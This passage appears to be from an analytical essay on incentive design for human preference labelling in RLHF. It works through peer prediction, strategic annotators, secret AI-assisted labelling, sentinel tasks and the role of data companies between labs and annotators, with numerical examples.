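*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) develops a principal-agent model specifically for preference labels. Annotators choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the model makes the same assumptions about preferences as reward modelling.

They propose three properties that a payment scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. Judging by the names, blind labelling should not be stable, honesty should be an equilibrium in some sense governed by the parameter ω, and annotators should gain by working harder. They conjecture that their candidate scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three, but in the abstract they say only that they hope to prove this.

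Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility looks the hardest to achieve. If it means that no uninformed equilibrium exists at all, a scheme that uses only labels cannot achieve it when reading takes effort, for the reason given above. The scheme would need some outside information, such as trusted annotators or items with known answers. In their setting, Dasgupta and Ghosh already achieve a weaker version, in which blind labelling remains stable but pays less than careful work.

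### Honest minorities

The main objection to paying for agreement is that it rewards annotators for predicting the majority. Suppose an annotator has read both answers and knows that only 20% of careful people share her preference. If she is paid a dollar for each match with a careful peer, she earns 20 cents on average by labelling honestly and 80 cents by labelling dishonestly. Subtracting chance agreement changes these amounts to −30 and +30 cents, so she still earns 60 cents more by labelling dishonestly.

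The theorems avoid this problem by limiting what annotators know. In these models, Ana's own preference is her best evidence of what others prefer. If she prefers A, others probably do too, so an honest report is also her best guess at theirs. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* defends this assumption for comparisons in particular, because two answers shown in shuffled order have no default choice. When reviewers instead grade papers as acceptable or not, someone who finds a paper weak may still report "acceptable" because nearly everyone says that about nearly every paper.

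This is a good reply for annotators with typical tastes and no other clues. It is less convincing for experienced annotators, who learn which answers their colleagues tend to choose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Carrot and Stick* that their scheme may fail when preferences are polarised, as on political questions. In their example, an early adopter of new phones might gain by misreporting because their pay depends on two people who value stability and low prices.

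Minorities can lose out even if everyone is honest. Take the careful annotator from the earlier example whose group splits 65 to 35 on pairs where others split 80 to 20:

| Strategy, when peers read and report honestly | Match rate | Bonus after subtraction | Net of 10¢ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical annotator, honest | 68% | 18¢ | 8¢ |
| Annotator from the other group, honest | 59% | 9¢ | −1¢ |
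| Anyone who reads and reports the majority's choice | 80% | 30¢ | 20¢ |

The annotator from the other group gains 21 cents by conforming, compared with 12 for a typical annotator. If this annotator refuses to conform, reading costs more than it earns, so the annotator does best to stop reading or leave. Either way, that group's preferences disappear from the data. Conformity also makes the remaining labels look too certain. If everyone reports the majority's choice, an 80–20 pair looks unanimous, and the reward model learns a much larger difference between the answers than the true one of 1.39 points.

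Whether this matters depends on what the lab wants from its annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several roles for them. If annotators stand in for the designers' judgement, or supply evidence about facts, agreement suggests they are converging on a real standard. If they are supposed to represent the range of views in a population, there is no reason to expect much agreement. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to comparing two proofs than two answers about abortion.

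One possible remedy is to compare annotators with peers who share their tastes, as the Last.fm version does with friends. The buyer would need to know the groups in advance, and members of a small group could coordinate more easily. Another is to use a large, representative pool. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when participants' prior beliefs differ but come from a common distribution. In a small pool, someone might profit from a lie tailored to one peer's beliefs, but such lies stop being profitable when the peer could be anyone in a large pool. The required pool size is roughly inversely proportional to the gain from lying that the buyer will tolerate. The result limits the incentive to lie but doesn't guarantee an honest minority equal pay.

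An older scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and bases pay on both. Its designers intended it for questions without a correct answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantees require very many people to answer each question, which is too expensive for paid labelling.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

Some annotators may read every answer carefully and still misreport, because they want the model to share their preferences. Paying more for careful reading doesn't prevent this. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies annotators who report the strength of a preference on a scale from 0 to 1. If the lab averages the reports, an annotator whose true value is 0.7 can report 1 to pull the average upward.

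Taking the median is a common defence against exaggeration, but it fails in their model, where annotators want as much influence as possible over many rounds. The median annotator has the most influence under this rule, so everyone converges on a common number, which may be unrelated to anyone's preference.

Their solution uses influence in place of money. After each round, the lab observes which answer customers actually preferred, recorded as 1 or 0, and multiplies each annotator's weight by

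1 − α × (average squared difference between report and outcome)

where α sets how fast weights fall. An annotator who believes that the chance is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so exaggeration costs influence. With five annotators and 100 rounds, their formula gives an α of about 0.12. If the belief is correct, an annotator who exaggerates in this way throughout ends up with about a third of the weight of an honest one. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is optimal under this rule. They also show that the lab's total loss, compared with relying on the best annotator from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

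The scheme depends on customers revealing the right answer for each pair, which buyers of preference labels usually don't know. The simulations also used randomly generated preferences and outcomes rather than real ones.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without such a check, a single strategic annotator can make some existing training methods almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole. In the paper's example, an annotator who disagrees strongly with the rest gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But any training method that removes every incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of annotators.

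## Annotators who can let an AI choose the label

Instead of guessing, an annotator who doesn't want to read the answers can paste both into a chatbot and submit its choice, or accept the suggestion that some labelling interfaces display. Effort then improves the label only on items the AI would have got wrong, and these become rarer as the AI gets better.

### The bonus when the AI is usually right

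Suppose each item has a right answer, the AI suggests it with probability a, and the annotator's effort e is the share of the AI's mistakes that they find and correct. The label is right with probability

a + (1 − a)e

When a = ½, this is the coin-flip model with e in place of the commitment rate. If each correct label earns b, the marginal reward for effort is b(1 − a).

Suppose effort e costs the annotator 10e² cents per item, so catching every mistake (e = 1) costs 10 cents. The annotator chooses e so that b(1 − a) = 20e. To get e = 0.8, the buyer must pay b = 16/(1 − a) cents per correct label.

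| AI is right | Bonus per correct label | Label accuracy | Average pay per label | Average pay for copying the AI | Pay per corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.32 | 90% | $0.29 | $0.16 | $0.72 |
| 80% | $0.80 | 96% | $0.77 | $0.64 | $4.80 |
| 98% | $8.00 | 99.6% | $7.97 | $7.84 | $498 |

The effort costs 6.4 cents in every row, but the bonus grows without limit as a approaches 1. The price of a corrected mistake grows even faster, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

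A buyer who leaves the bonus at 80 cents while the AI improves will at first get worse labels. When the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, the annotator's effort falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and label accuracy drops from 96% to just under 94%. It returns to 96% only when the AI is right 95% of the time. Label accuracy also depends on how accurate the annotator believes the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) stresses the role of such beliefs in its study of workers who misjudge what an AI can do. With the same bonus, an annotator who thinks an 80% accurate AI is right 98% of the time chooses an effort of 0.08, and label accuracy falls to 82%.

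Economists described the effort condition before chatbots were common. In Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a person and an AI both look for the best project, and the person's search is useful only when the AI's fails. In their simplest example, where the principal's and the person's interests are aligned, the principal's payoff is 1 without any AI, 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and 1 again with a perfect AI. A principal may therefore prefer an AI less reliable than the best available. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people choose their own effort.

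Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the rising cost of paying people to stay vigilant the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may rationally give up on oversight and accept occasional failures. Oversight costs less if the AI fails predictably, because people know where to look. An experiment on AI-assisted decisions, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), is consistent with this. It found that a uniform bonus could misdirect effort, while a bonus aimed at the cases where people contributed most improved accuracy.

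AI can also raise the pay needed to motivate careful labelling by making it easier to label carelessly. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that pay cannot be negative, that high effort always succeeds and that low effort succeeds with probability q. To motivate high effort, the payment for success must then be at least the difference in effort costs divided by 1 − q. Suppose careful labelling costs the annotator 10 cents in effort, a quick look costs 4 cents, and q = 0.8. The buyer must pay 30 cents. If AI cuts the two effort costs to 9 cents and 1 cent, the buyer must pay 40 cents, even though careful work has become easier. They show that firms may instead offer low-paid, low-effort jobs, even when the high-effort job would create more value.

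### Does every pay rule collapse?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether a cleverer contract could avoid the rising bonus. In their model, the buyer supplies an AI that errs with probability p = 1 − a. Effort raises the annotator's chance of catching an error, but each extra unit helps less and costs more than the last. Pay cannot be negative, and the annotator knows p and the pay rule.

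Yin and colleagues prove that if a risk-neutral annotator's pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p to sustain a given level of effort. If pay can depend on correctness in any increasing way, and the annotator may be risk-averse, the utility of average pay must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). When the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, p falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so 1/p grows tenfold and log(1/p) about 2.4-fold. The more general result covers random spot checks and golden questions. It also covers pay for agreement with other annotators, which Yin and colleagues treat as a noisy function of correctness.

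The second result is weaker than it sounds, because its proof requires one pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate, and a buyer who knows the AI's error rate can fit the rule to it. For example, if the AI is 98% accurate, the buyer could check 100 labels at random from a batch of 1,000 and pay $125 if all 100 are right. An annotator who copied every label from the AI would be paid 13% of the time. With the effort costs above, the annotator does best by catching every mistake, and the buyer pays 12.5 cents per label instead of about $8.

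The buyer spends part of what it saves on pay on checks. The sample has to be large enough to contain some of the AI's mistakes, so the number of checks must grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. The scheme also assumes, as Yin and colleagues do, that full effort never produces a wrong label. If careful work failed even 1% of checks, a far lower rate than the noise in preference labels implies, a fully careful annotator would win only 37% of the time.

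### Planting wrong suggestions

Yin and colleagues propose that the buyer show a wrong AI suggestion on a random share s of items, which they call sentinel tasks. The buyer knows the right answers to these and pays a bonus b for each one the annotator gets right, so an annotator who always accepts the suggestion gets no bonus. For a risk-neutral annotator, the marginal reward for effort is s × b, regardless of how accurate the AI is on ordinary items. In the running example, e = 0.8 requires s × b = 16 cents. With 5% sentinels, the bonus is $3.20 and average pay is 12.8 cents per label, whether the AI is right 80% or 98% of the time.

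An ordinary golden question doesn't have this effect, because the AI will usually get it right and copying will pass.

Sentinels need to be hard for annotators to recognise, but not impossible. An annotator's effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel, and disappears only if they think there is no chance that it is. The buyer can create sentinels by altering the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave errors that look unnatural. The buyer can also reuse real AI mistakes that earlier annotators corrected, but the number of these is limited.

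The scheme works best when the buyer controls the AI. If annotators use their own chatbots, the buyer has to find items that those chatbots get wrong, and Yin and colleagues concede that this distorts the mix of items. The buyer would also have to replace the items whenever the chatbots improved.

For preference labels, the harder requirement to meet is a known correct label. When one answer is plainly better, the annotator can spot a reversed suggestion without reading closely. When the answers are close, the buyer has no correct label to reward. The scheme suits pairs between these extremes, such as two long proofs, one of which contains an error that takes work to find.

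### Sentinels on a labelling budget

Yin and colleagues apply the scheme to a buyer who wants to estimate a quantity, such as an average, as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. The buyer starts with the AI's predictions for every item and adds corrections from annotators, who label only some of the items. The buyer scales up these corrections to account for unlabelled items and missed mistakes. If annotators catch 80% of the AI's mistakes, the adjustment for missed mistakes multiplies each correction by 1.25.

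The buyer chooses which items to send out, how many sentinels to include and how large a bonus to offer. An item's chance of being labelled should be proportional to the square root of the AI's expected squared error on it. With a risk-neutral annotator, quadratic effort costs and a fixed share of sentinels, the best bonus makes total bonus pay equal to total base pay.

They tested the method on a Pew survey about approval of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's post-election messages, and on protein data. For a confidence interval of the same width, it cost about 80% less than the comparison methods on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. It still gave narrower intervals when annotators made only 25 to 75% of the effort the buyer expected, and when they underestimated the frequency of sentinels by a fifth.

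The annotators in these experiments were simulations that followed the assumed effort rule, and the buyer in the comparison methods had to pay enough to induce e = 0.8. The savings therefore show what sentinels are worth if the model is right, but the experiments did not test how people would respond to them. The experiments also estimated statistical quantities rather than producing training labels. The general version covers logistic regression, and therefore a simple Bradley-Terry model with fixed features, but not the large neural networks that labs train.

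### How often annotators use AI in secret

Many buyers want unaided human judgements and forbid AI. Measured rates of hidden use vary enormously with the platform, the task and the method.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise abstracts. A follow-up on the research platform Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use*, found that asking workers not to use AI, or making it inconvenient, reduced use but left it common. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites use by up to 24% of workers explicitly asked not to use AI.

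Newer figures differ sharply between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk showed signs of AI use in the same five-minute survey. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. It examined ChatGPT histories donated by Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that AI had helped with 1% of their submissions. Excluding the top 5% of workers lowered this to 0.4%. In a separate survey, 11% of workers who were asked directly admitted having ever used AI on a submission. The 1% figure could be too low, because the donated histories don't cover other chatbots and heavy users may be less willing to donate.

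The same study found 60 submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI and had reached a payment decision. The researchers who had commissioned the work paid for all 60. That would be unlikely if buyers caught much more than 5% of such work. At a 5% catch rate, the no-shirking wage given by the formula is at least 3.2 times the cost of careful work, even with a 90% chance of further batches.

With so little risk, the simple model predicts that nearly everyone would copy, but apparently that doesn't happen on Prolific. Some workers may be honest regardless of incentives, and many survey questions take less time to answer than to paste into a chatbot. The second reason is weaker for preference labels, where copying can save several minutes of reading. None of these studies measured preference labelling, so the rate there could be well above or below theirs. *Measuring Economic Determinants of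 AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial of technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties with about 3,000 participants. It runs until the end of the year.

AI use will be harder to detect in preference labels than in written work, because a click on one of two answers has no writing style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers who had noticed AI use described the signs, and the most common was an AI-like writing style, which 64% mentioned.

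### Why copied labels pass the usual checks

An annotator who chooses labels by coin flip contradicts themselves on half of repeated items, but one who copies an AI does so only when the AI does, which may be less often than a careful person would. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that even an early ChatGPT agreed with itself more than crowd workers or trained annotators agreed with each other. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent.

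Comparing annotators with each other makes the problem worse. Two annotators who copy the same AI always match if its choice is stable, so they profit just as two who always pick the longer answer do. In the earlier 80–20 example, a $1 bonus after subtracting chance agreement pays them 50 cents per item, compared with 18 cents if both read honestly. If Ben reads honestly and Ana copies an AI that always picks the popular answer, she still earns 30 cents.

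Experts don't solve the problem either. The supervisor in that example, who picks the popular answer 90% of the time, agrees with an honest reader on 74% of pairs. An annotator who copies the AI agrees with the supervisor more often than that if the AI picks the popular answer more than 80% of the time. On preference questions, an honest annotator loses to a perfect AI because the AI picks what most people would choose and the annotator is sometimes in the minority, whereas on factual questions careful work at worst ties with it.

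Like the length rule, copying an AI's labels can harm the lab more than labelling by coin flip, because every copied label repeats the AI's biases. The lab could also have bought the same labels directly from the AI for a fraction of the price.

### Paying for what the AI does not know

One remedy is to reward annotators only for agreement that an AI's labels cannot explain. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a version for written reviews that measures how well one review predicts another after accounting for a commonly known synopsis. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed a version for labels in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

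The buyer first has an AI label the items. Ana gains a point if her label on an item she shares with Ben matches his, and loses a point if that label matches Ben's label on a different item to which the AI gave the same label as the shared one. If both copy the AI, their labels match in both comparisons and they score zero. Honest readers can still score above zero, because they notice things about the shared item that the AI missed.

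How much they score depends on how much the AI misses. In the 80–20 example, suppose the AI picks the popular answer with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the readers' own tastes. An honest reader with honest peers scores 0.72a(1 − a) on average:

| AI picks the popular answer | Honest reader's average score | Value of a point needed to cover 10¢ of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | $0.56 |
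| 80% | 0.115 | $0.87 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $2.92 |
| 98% | 0.014 | $7.09 |

Incentive collapse therefore returns in another form. Average pay could stay at 10 cents if annotators accepted large losses on some items. If pay for an item could not fall below zero, the buyer would have to add the value of one point to every payment, and at 98% an annotator who copied the AI would collect $7.09 per label.

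Zhang and colleagues prove that honest work earns the highest score if the buyer's AI accounts for nearly all the correlation between copied labels, and between copied labels and the truth. This condition generally failed when they tested it with five language models, because two answers from the same model remained correlated even after they allowed for a third. A weaker condition held when the buyer used the same model as the copiers: human labels had more in common with each other than copied labels had with human labels or with other copied labels. This makes honest work better than copying or guessing on some or all items, but someone who reads every item and then blends their own judgement with the AI's could still gain.

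They then tested whether the score could detect cheating annotators. One of their datasets has 10,461 preference comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. For the test, they replaced some annotators with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common label. They measured how often a randomly chosen original annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen simulated one, so 0.5 is no better than luck.

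| Method | Average | Worst tenth of cases, at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement minus chance | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Estimating each annotator's error rates | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Agreement where both differ from the AI | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Zhang and colleagues' score | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The older methods did well when there were few copiers, since a lone copier looks like an outlier. They got worse as copiers became common enough to agree with each other.

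An average of 0.85 means that a cheat outscores an honest annotator about one time in seven, which is a high error rate for deciding who loses work. The buyer also has to guess which AI the annotators use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator against several candidates and keeping the lowest score, but this can lower honest annotators' scores too. The strongest model they tested was GPT-4. Today's models probably predict human preferences better, which would leave less of what the score rewards, agreement among annotators that the AI doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI clearly surpasses people at a task, this remaining agreement may consist of shared mistakes, and the method would then pay annotators for them.

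## The data company between lab and annotator

In much of the industry, a data company is the principal of its annotators: it sets their pay and decides how many checks on their work to pay for. It is also the agent of the lab, which receives the labels but sees little of how the company obtained them. Liu and colleagues leave the data company out of their contract model.

### How many labels to check

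Under proportional pay, the buyer's loss from hidden effort falls as 1/n, so it equals A/n for some constant A. If each check costs k, the buyer wants to minimise

A/n + kn

One more check reduces the first term by about A/n² and adds k to the second. The two balance at

n = √(A/k)

where the total is 2√(Ak), and the buyer spends as much on checks as it still loses to hidden effort. The risk-averse annotator in the running example cost the buyer an extra $2.81 at 100 checks, so A is about $281. At a dollar per check, this gives the earlier answer of 17. At one cent it gives 168, and the total cost is $3.35.

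Under a bonus contract, the loss is about B/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If each check costs k, the best number of checks is (B/2k)^(2/3), ignoring the logarithm. Setting B at $100 roughly fits the earlier results for 100 and 400 checks. With that value, the logarithm included and checks at one cent each, the best number is about 190, and the total cost, including the loss, is about $5. If the price of a check falls to a quarter of a cent, the best number rises by a factor of 2.4 under the bonus and 2 under proportional pay.

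More informative checks reduce A. Suppose a batch has 1,000 labels, so paying an annotator to repeat one costs about 18 cents. If careful annotators contradict themselves only 1% of the time, A drops to about $12, and eight repeats bring the total cost to around $3. Comparing labels with a supervisor's, at a dollar per item, costs about $33. But repeats don't catch annotators who follow a fixed rule or copy an AI.

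### A company that gains nothing from care

The formula assumes that whoever pays for the checks also benefits from the care they produce. Adding the data company to the running example separates the payer from the beneficiary. The lab pays the company a price P for each batch, the company chooses the pay rule and the number of checks, and the annotator chooses η.

A careful batch, with η = 0.944, is worth $477 to the lab. It costs the company about $178, of which $175 is basic pay and $3 covers checks and the annotator's risk. A batch of random labels is worth nothing to the lab. It also costs the company nothing, because the annotator's outside option is worth nothing.

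If P is fixed and the lab doesn't test the labels, the company earns P − $178 from a careful batch and P from a random one. The company therefore buys no checks and pays a flat rate, and annotators label at random. A lab that foresees this won't pay for the labels. This is an equilibrium because none of the three can do better by changing only their own behaviour, but it forgoes the $299 that careful labelling would have created.

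Horton and Chilton argue that once an employer has set up quality control, a worker is essentially playing against nature, meaning conditions that don't respond strategically. With a data company between the lab and the annotator, the amount of quality control is itself a strategic choice.

Most real cases lie between a fixed price and one that fully reflects the value of the labels. The next table shows what the company would choose if its revenue rose by some fraction of each extra dollar of label value. It assumes that annotators receive proportional pay and that each check costs one cent.

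| Company's gain per extra dollar of label value | Care, η | Checks per batch | Value of labels | Value minus pay and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.94 | 168 | $477 | $299 |
| $0.50 | 0.58 | 100 | $324 | $259 |
| $0.25 | 0.34 | 57 | $210 | $188 |
| $0.10 | 0.16 | 27 | $115 | $110 |
| $0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Even with a weak link between price and quality, where the price rises by only 25 cents for each extra dollar of quality, the three parties together still get 63% of the possible gain. This depends on the first units of care costing little and adding a lot of value, as they do in the example. If the company first had to hire supervisors and build a checking system, a weak link might not cover that fixed cost, and the company would do no checking.

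### Lab audits

Suppose the lab compares 20 labels from each batch with its own supervisor's choices and pays only if at least 13 agree. With the 80–20 pairs and the supervisor from earlier sections, a careful batch fails 15% of the time and a random one 87% of the time. If the company can deliver only these two kinds of batch, it prefers the careful one when

P × (0.87 − 0.15) ≥ $178

which requires a price of about $249. The company then averages a profit of $33 per batch, because a random batch would also earn $33 by luck.

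But the company can also deliver an intermediate η by checking less and paying less for good results. At $249, its best choice is an η of about 0.57, which passes the audit 55% of the time and leaves the company about $75. To make η = 0.944 the best choice under the same audit, the lab would have to pay about $680, more than the labels are worth. The pass mark therefore creates the same difficulty for the lab as it does for a company paying annotators.

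The lab has one advantage, since it doesn't need to know how careful each annotator was. Fulfilling a contract for 2,000 batches with careful labels would cost the company $356,000, somewhat less than the price of a small contract as Lambert describes it. If the lab audits one label from each batch, it can estimate the average η with a standard error of about 0.04. The company would need 336,000 checks to set pay for each annotator at the rate above.

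With such a precise measure, the lab can pay nothing for agreement up to 62% and then about $17 per batch for each further percentage point. Careful work averages 72.7% agreement, so the company just covers its $178 cost, and any other level of care would lose it money. Chance variation in the audits would still typically move the company's total revenue by about $34,000. The company would want a margin for that risk, unless the lab reduced it by auditing more labels.

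Some buyers already do their own scoring. *GIM* (2026), a test of AI models on tasks that combine several cognitive skills, includes a study of people working with AI. The data company Labelbox recruited, vetted and paid the participants, while the researchers approved each participant's profile and scored the answers. Preference labels are much harder to score than the answers to those tasks.

The way vendors are paid can also reduce quality. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that paying them per transaction may encourage speed, and suggests that a flat rate combined with quality metrics may encourage better annotations. In the three-party model, only the metrics give the company a reason to check the annotators' work.

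### Renewal

A lab can also threaten to take its business elsewhere. The condition has the same form as the no-shirking wage, with the company's cost of a careful batch, C, in place of the annotator's effort:

P ≥ C(1 + (1 − ρ)/(qρ))

Here q is the chance that the lab catches a careless batch and ρ is the chance of further business. Since the lab won't pay more than $477 for labels that cost $178 to produce, a 10% chance of detection is enough only if further business is at least 86% likely. If the lab catches half of careless batches, a 54% chance of further business is enough.

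Renewal doesn't remove the low-care equilibrium. If the lab expects random labels, it offers so little that the company has no future profit to lose. A lab that ends contracts for reasons unrelated to quality lowers ρ for careful and careless companies alike.

### Blaming the prompts

A company usually knows more than the lab about why agreement is low. In the example, the signal strength c is 0.48. Suppose the company says this month's pairs were unusually close and that c was only 0.40. Careful work would then produce 69% agreement, and the lab would have to lower its standard to keep an honest company in business. But if c was still 0.48, the company can reach 69% with η = 0.79 and save about $57 per batch.

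Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, analyse this problem for a firm that pays a contractor to collect data and train a classifier. They call it a hidden state because the firm doesn't know the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve. The contractor has an incentive to pretend that an easy task is hard. The best contract prevents this by leaving the contractor some profit on easy tasks and requiring less data on hard ones than the firm would want if it could observe the difficulty.

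In their model, a contractor who collects n examples produces a classifier with average accuracy

1 − θ − d/n^p

where θ is the lowest achievable error, d measures the complexity of the training method, and p sets how fast more data helps. Both sides are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that payment proportional to accuracy on a single test example can give the firm at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of its first-best payoff. The guarantee is 75% when p = 1. If collecting data is cheap enough, the firm can use the same contract without knowing θ.

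This seems to contradict the earlier result that pay per passed check, with a floor at zero, left the buyer with $23 out of a possible $259. The results differ because guesses are worth different amounts in the two models. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the firm's benefit by accuracy, so in a task with two equally common classes, a coin flip provides half of the maximum benefit. In the labelling example, a guesser passes half the checks but produces nothing of value. If perfect accuracy is worth 1 and the firm's first-best payoff is below 0.79, the 63% guarantee is less than the 0.5 the firm would get from flipping coins for free.

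Their contractor also provides only correctly labelled data and saves effort by collecting less of it, whereas a data company can deliver the full number of labels but take less care over them. Their results on test size apply more easily to data companies. The number of test examples needed to make hidden effort unimportant grows only with the logarithm of d, while the number needed to train a model grows in proportion to d. As with pooled audits, the buyer can judge the work with far less data than it would need to do the work itself.

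### Choosing between data companies

Labs can also select companies that are already good instead of trying to motivate them. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) design an auction for this in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*. Each seller states a price per sample and a quality, and the buyer chooses the seller with the lowest price per unit of Fisher information. The winner receives the price at which it would have tied with the runner-up.

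If the information in a preference label is proportional to η², a company A that asks $1 per label at η = 0.6 is asking $2.78 per unit of information. Company B asks $2 per label at η = 0.9, which is $2.47 per unit. B wins despite asking twice as much per label, and it receives $2.25 per label, which matches A's price per unit of information. If A falsely claimed η = 0.9, it would win and receive $2 per label for work that costs it $1.

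To discourage such claims, the buyer tests the delivered data and voids the contract if the quality is too far below what the seller promised. Hu and colleagues show that a lenient test is enough. Under this test, sellers do nearly as well as possible by slightly understating their quality and slightly raising their price, and both distortions disappear as the purchase grows. The best quantity to buy follows another square-root rule, √(βV/p), where β is the value the buyer places on accuracy, V is the inverse of the information per sample and p is now the price.

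Hu and colleagues treat each seller's quality as fixed. This assumption fits differences in recruitment or expertise, but a data company can reduce its checks after winning the contract. They also assume that the test can measure quality from the delivered data, which again raises the problem of distinguishing careless labels from honest disagreement.

### Models with an intermediary

Several published models include a firm between the buyer and the workers, but most study hidden costs rather than hidden effort. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a requester, a crowdsourcing platform and a pool of workers. The requester promises the platform a payment that depends on the outcome. The platform decides which worker to hire and at what price, and the requester cannot see how it does so. Workers know their own costs, but once hired they don't choose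 how hard to work.

In one example, a task succeeds half the time and yields a reward of 4 when it does. Two workers each have a cost anywhere between 0 and 1. A requester who deals with the workers directly can earn 1.33 on average. If the requester must go through a platform, it can earn at most 0.77 on average, by offering the platform 42% of the reward. The platform caps the price it pays workers to protect its margin, and a third of the time both workers' costs exceed the cap, so nobody does the task. Economists call this double marginalisation, because the requester and the platform each limit what they offer to improve their own terms.

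Bai and colleagues also show that the loss disappears as the number of workers grows, if the distribution of costs meets a standard condition. The loss to the lab may therefore be small when a data company has thousands of interchangeable annotators, but it could be larger for a project that needs one of a dozen specialists. When all workers have the same chances of success, Bai and colleagues find that giving the platform a fixed share of the reward is optimal, which also supports linking the company's price to quality.

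Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, are more pessimistic. They compare a platform that buys content directly from creators with one that buys through a broker, and give Scale AI as an example of a broker. The platform and the broker agree on quantities and a total price before anyone knows the creators' costs. If a creator's cost could be anywhere from $1 to $2 per unit, the broker has to offer $2 because the creator knows it has promised to deliver. Revenue and welfare are never higher in the brokered market than when a platform buys directly to maximise social welfare, and they are generally lower. The broker also makes no profit.

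They conjecture that this lose-lose effect is widespread, but the effect depends on each kind of content coming from a single representative creator. Annotators who compete for tasks have much less power to demand the highest price. Reports of projects adding workers until tasks run out suggest that the data company has the bargaining power.

*Market Design for AI* (2026) gives effort a larger role. Its intermediary collects a payment from an AI firm, pays creators for their efforts and has to break even. But payments can depend directly on effort, so the intermediary has no hidden effort to check. *Optimal Dynamic Contracts for a Large-Scale Principal-Agent Hierarchy* (2015) is the closest match to hidden effort at several levels. Each player pays the next based on noisy output, and the main idea is a payment scheme that lets the player at the top get everyone below to act in that player's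 interest.

None of these models includes both an annotator's hidden level of care and a company's hidden choice of checks. The small model above includes both, but its numbers are only illustrative.

### When the company withholds pay

Annotators also have to trust the company to pay. If they expect to receive an earned bonus b only with probability h, it motivates them as much as a guaranteed bonus of hb. In the earlier example with a floor at zero, a $190 bonus led to careful work, but below about $187 annotators did better by guessing. They will therefore guess if they believe there is a 2% chance that the company will withhold an earned bonus.

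The company can promise more, but a larger bonus also gives it more to gain by breaking the promise. If it loses the annotator's trust by doing so, and would otherwise have made a profit g on each future batch, keeping the promise is worthwhile when

b ≤ ρg/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is again the chance of another batch. For a $190 bonus, g has to be at least $21 if ρ = 0.9 and $190 if ρ = 0.5. If the company can easily replace an annotator who leaves, it loses much less and the promise is less credible.

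A known end date makes the problem worse. In the last week of a six-week project, the company has no future profit to protect, so it keeps the bonus money. Annotators expect this and guess at the labels that week. The company then has no future profit to protect in week five either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. Companies that run many projects and care about their reputation can avoid this, as long as annotators hear about broken promises and can work elsewhere.

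The company can make its promise to pay bonuses more credible by committing a fixed sum to a group of annotators and dividing it among those with the best scores. It then saves nothing by marking good work as bad, although it could still favour some annotators over others. Alternatively, the lab could hold the bonus money and pay it out according to its own scores.

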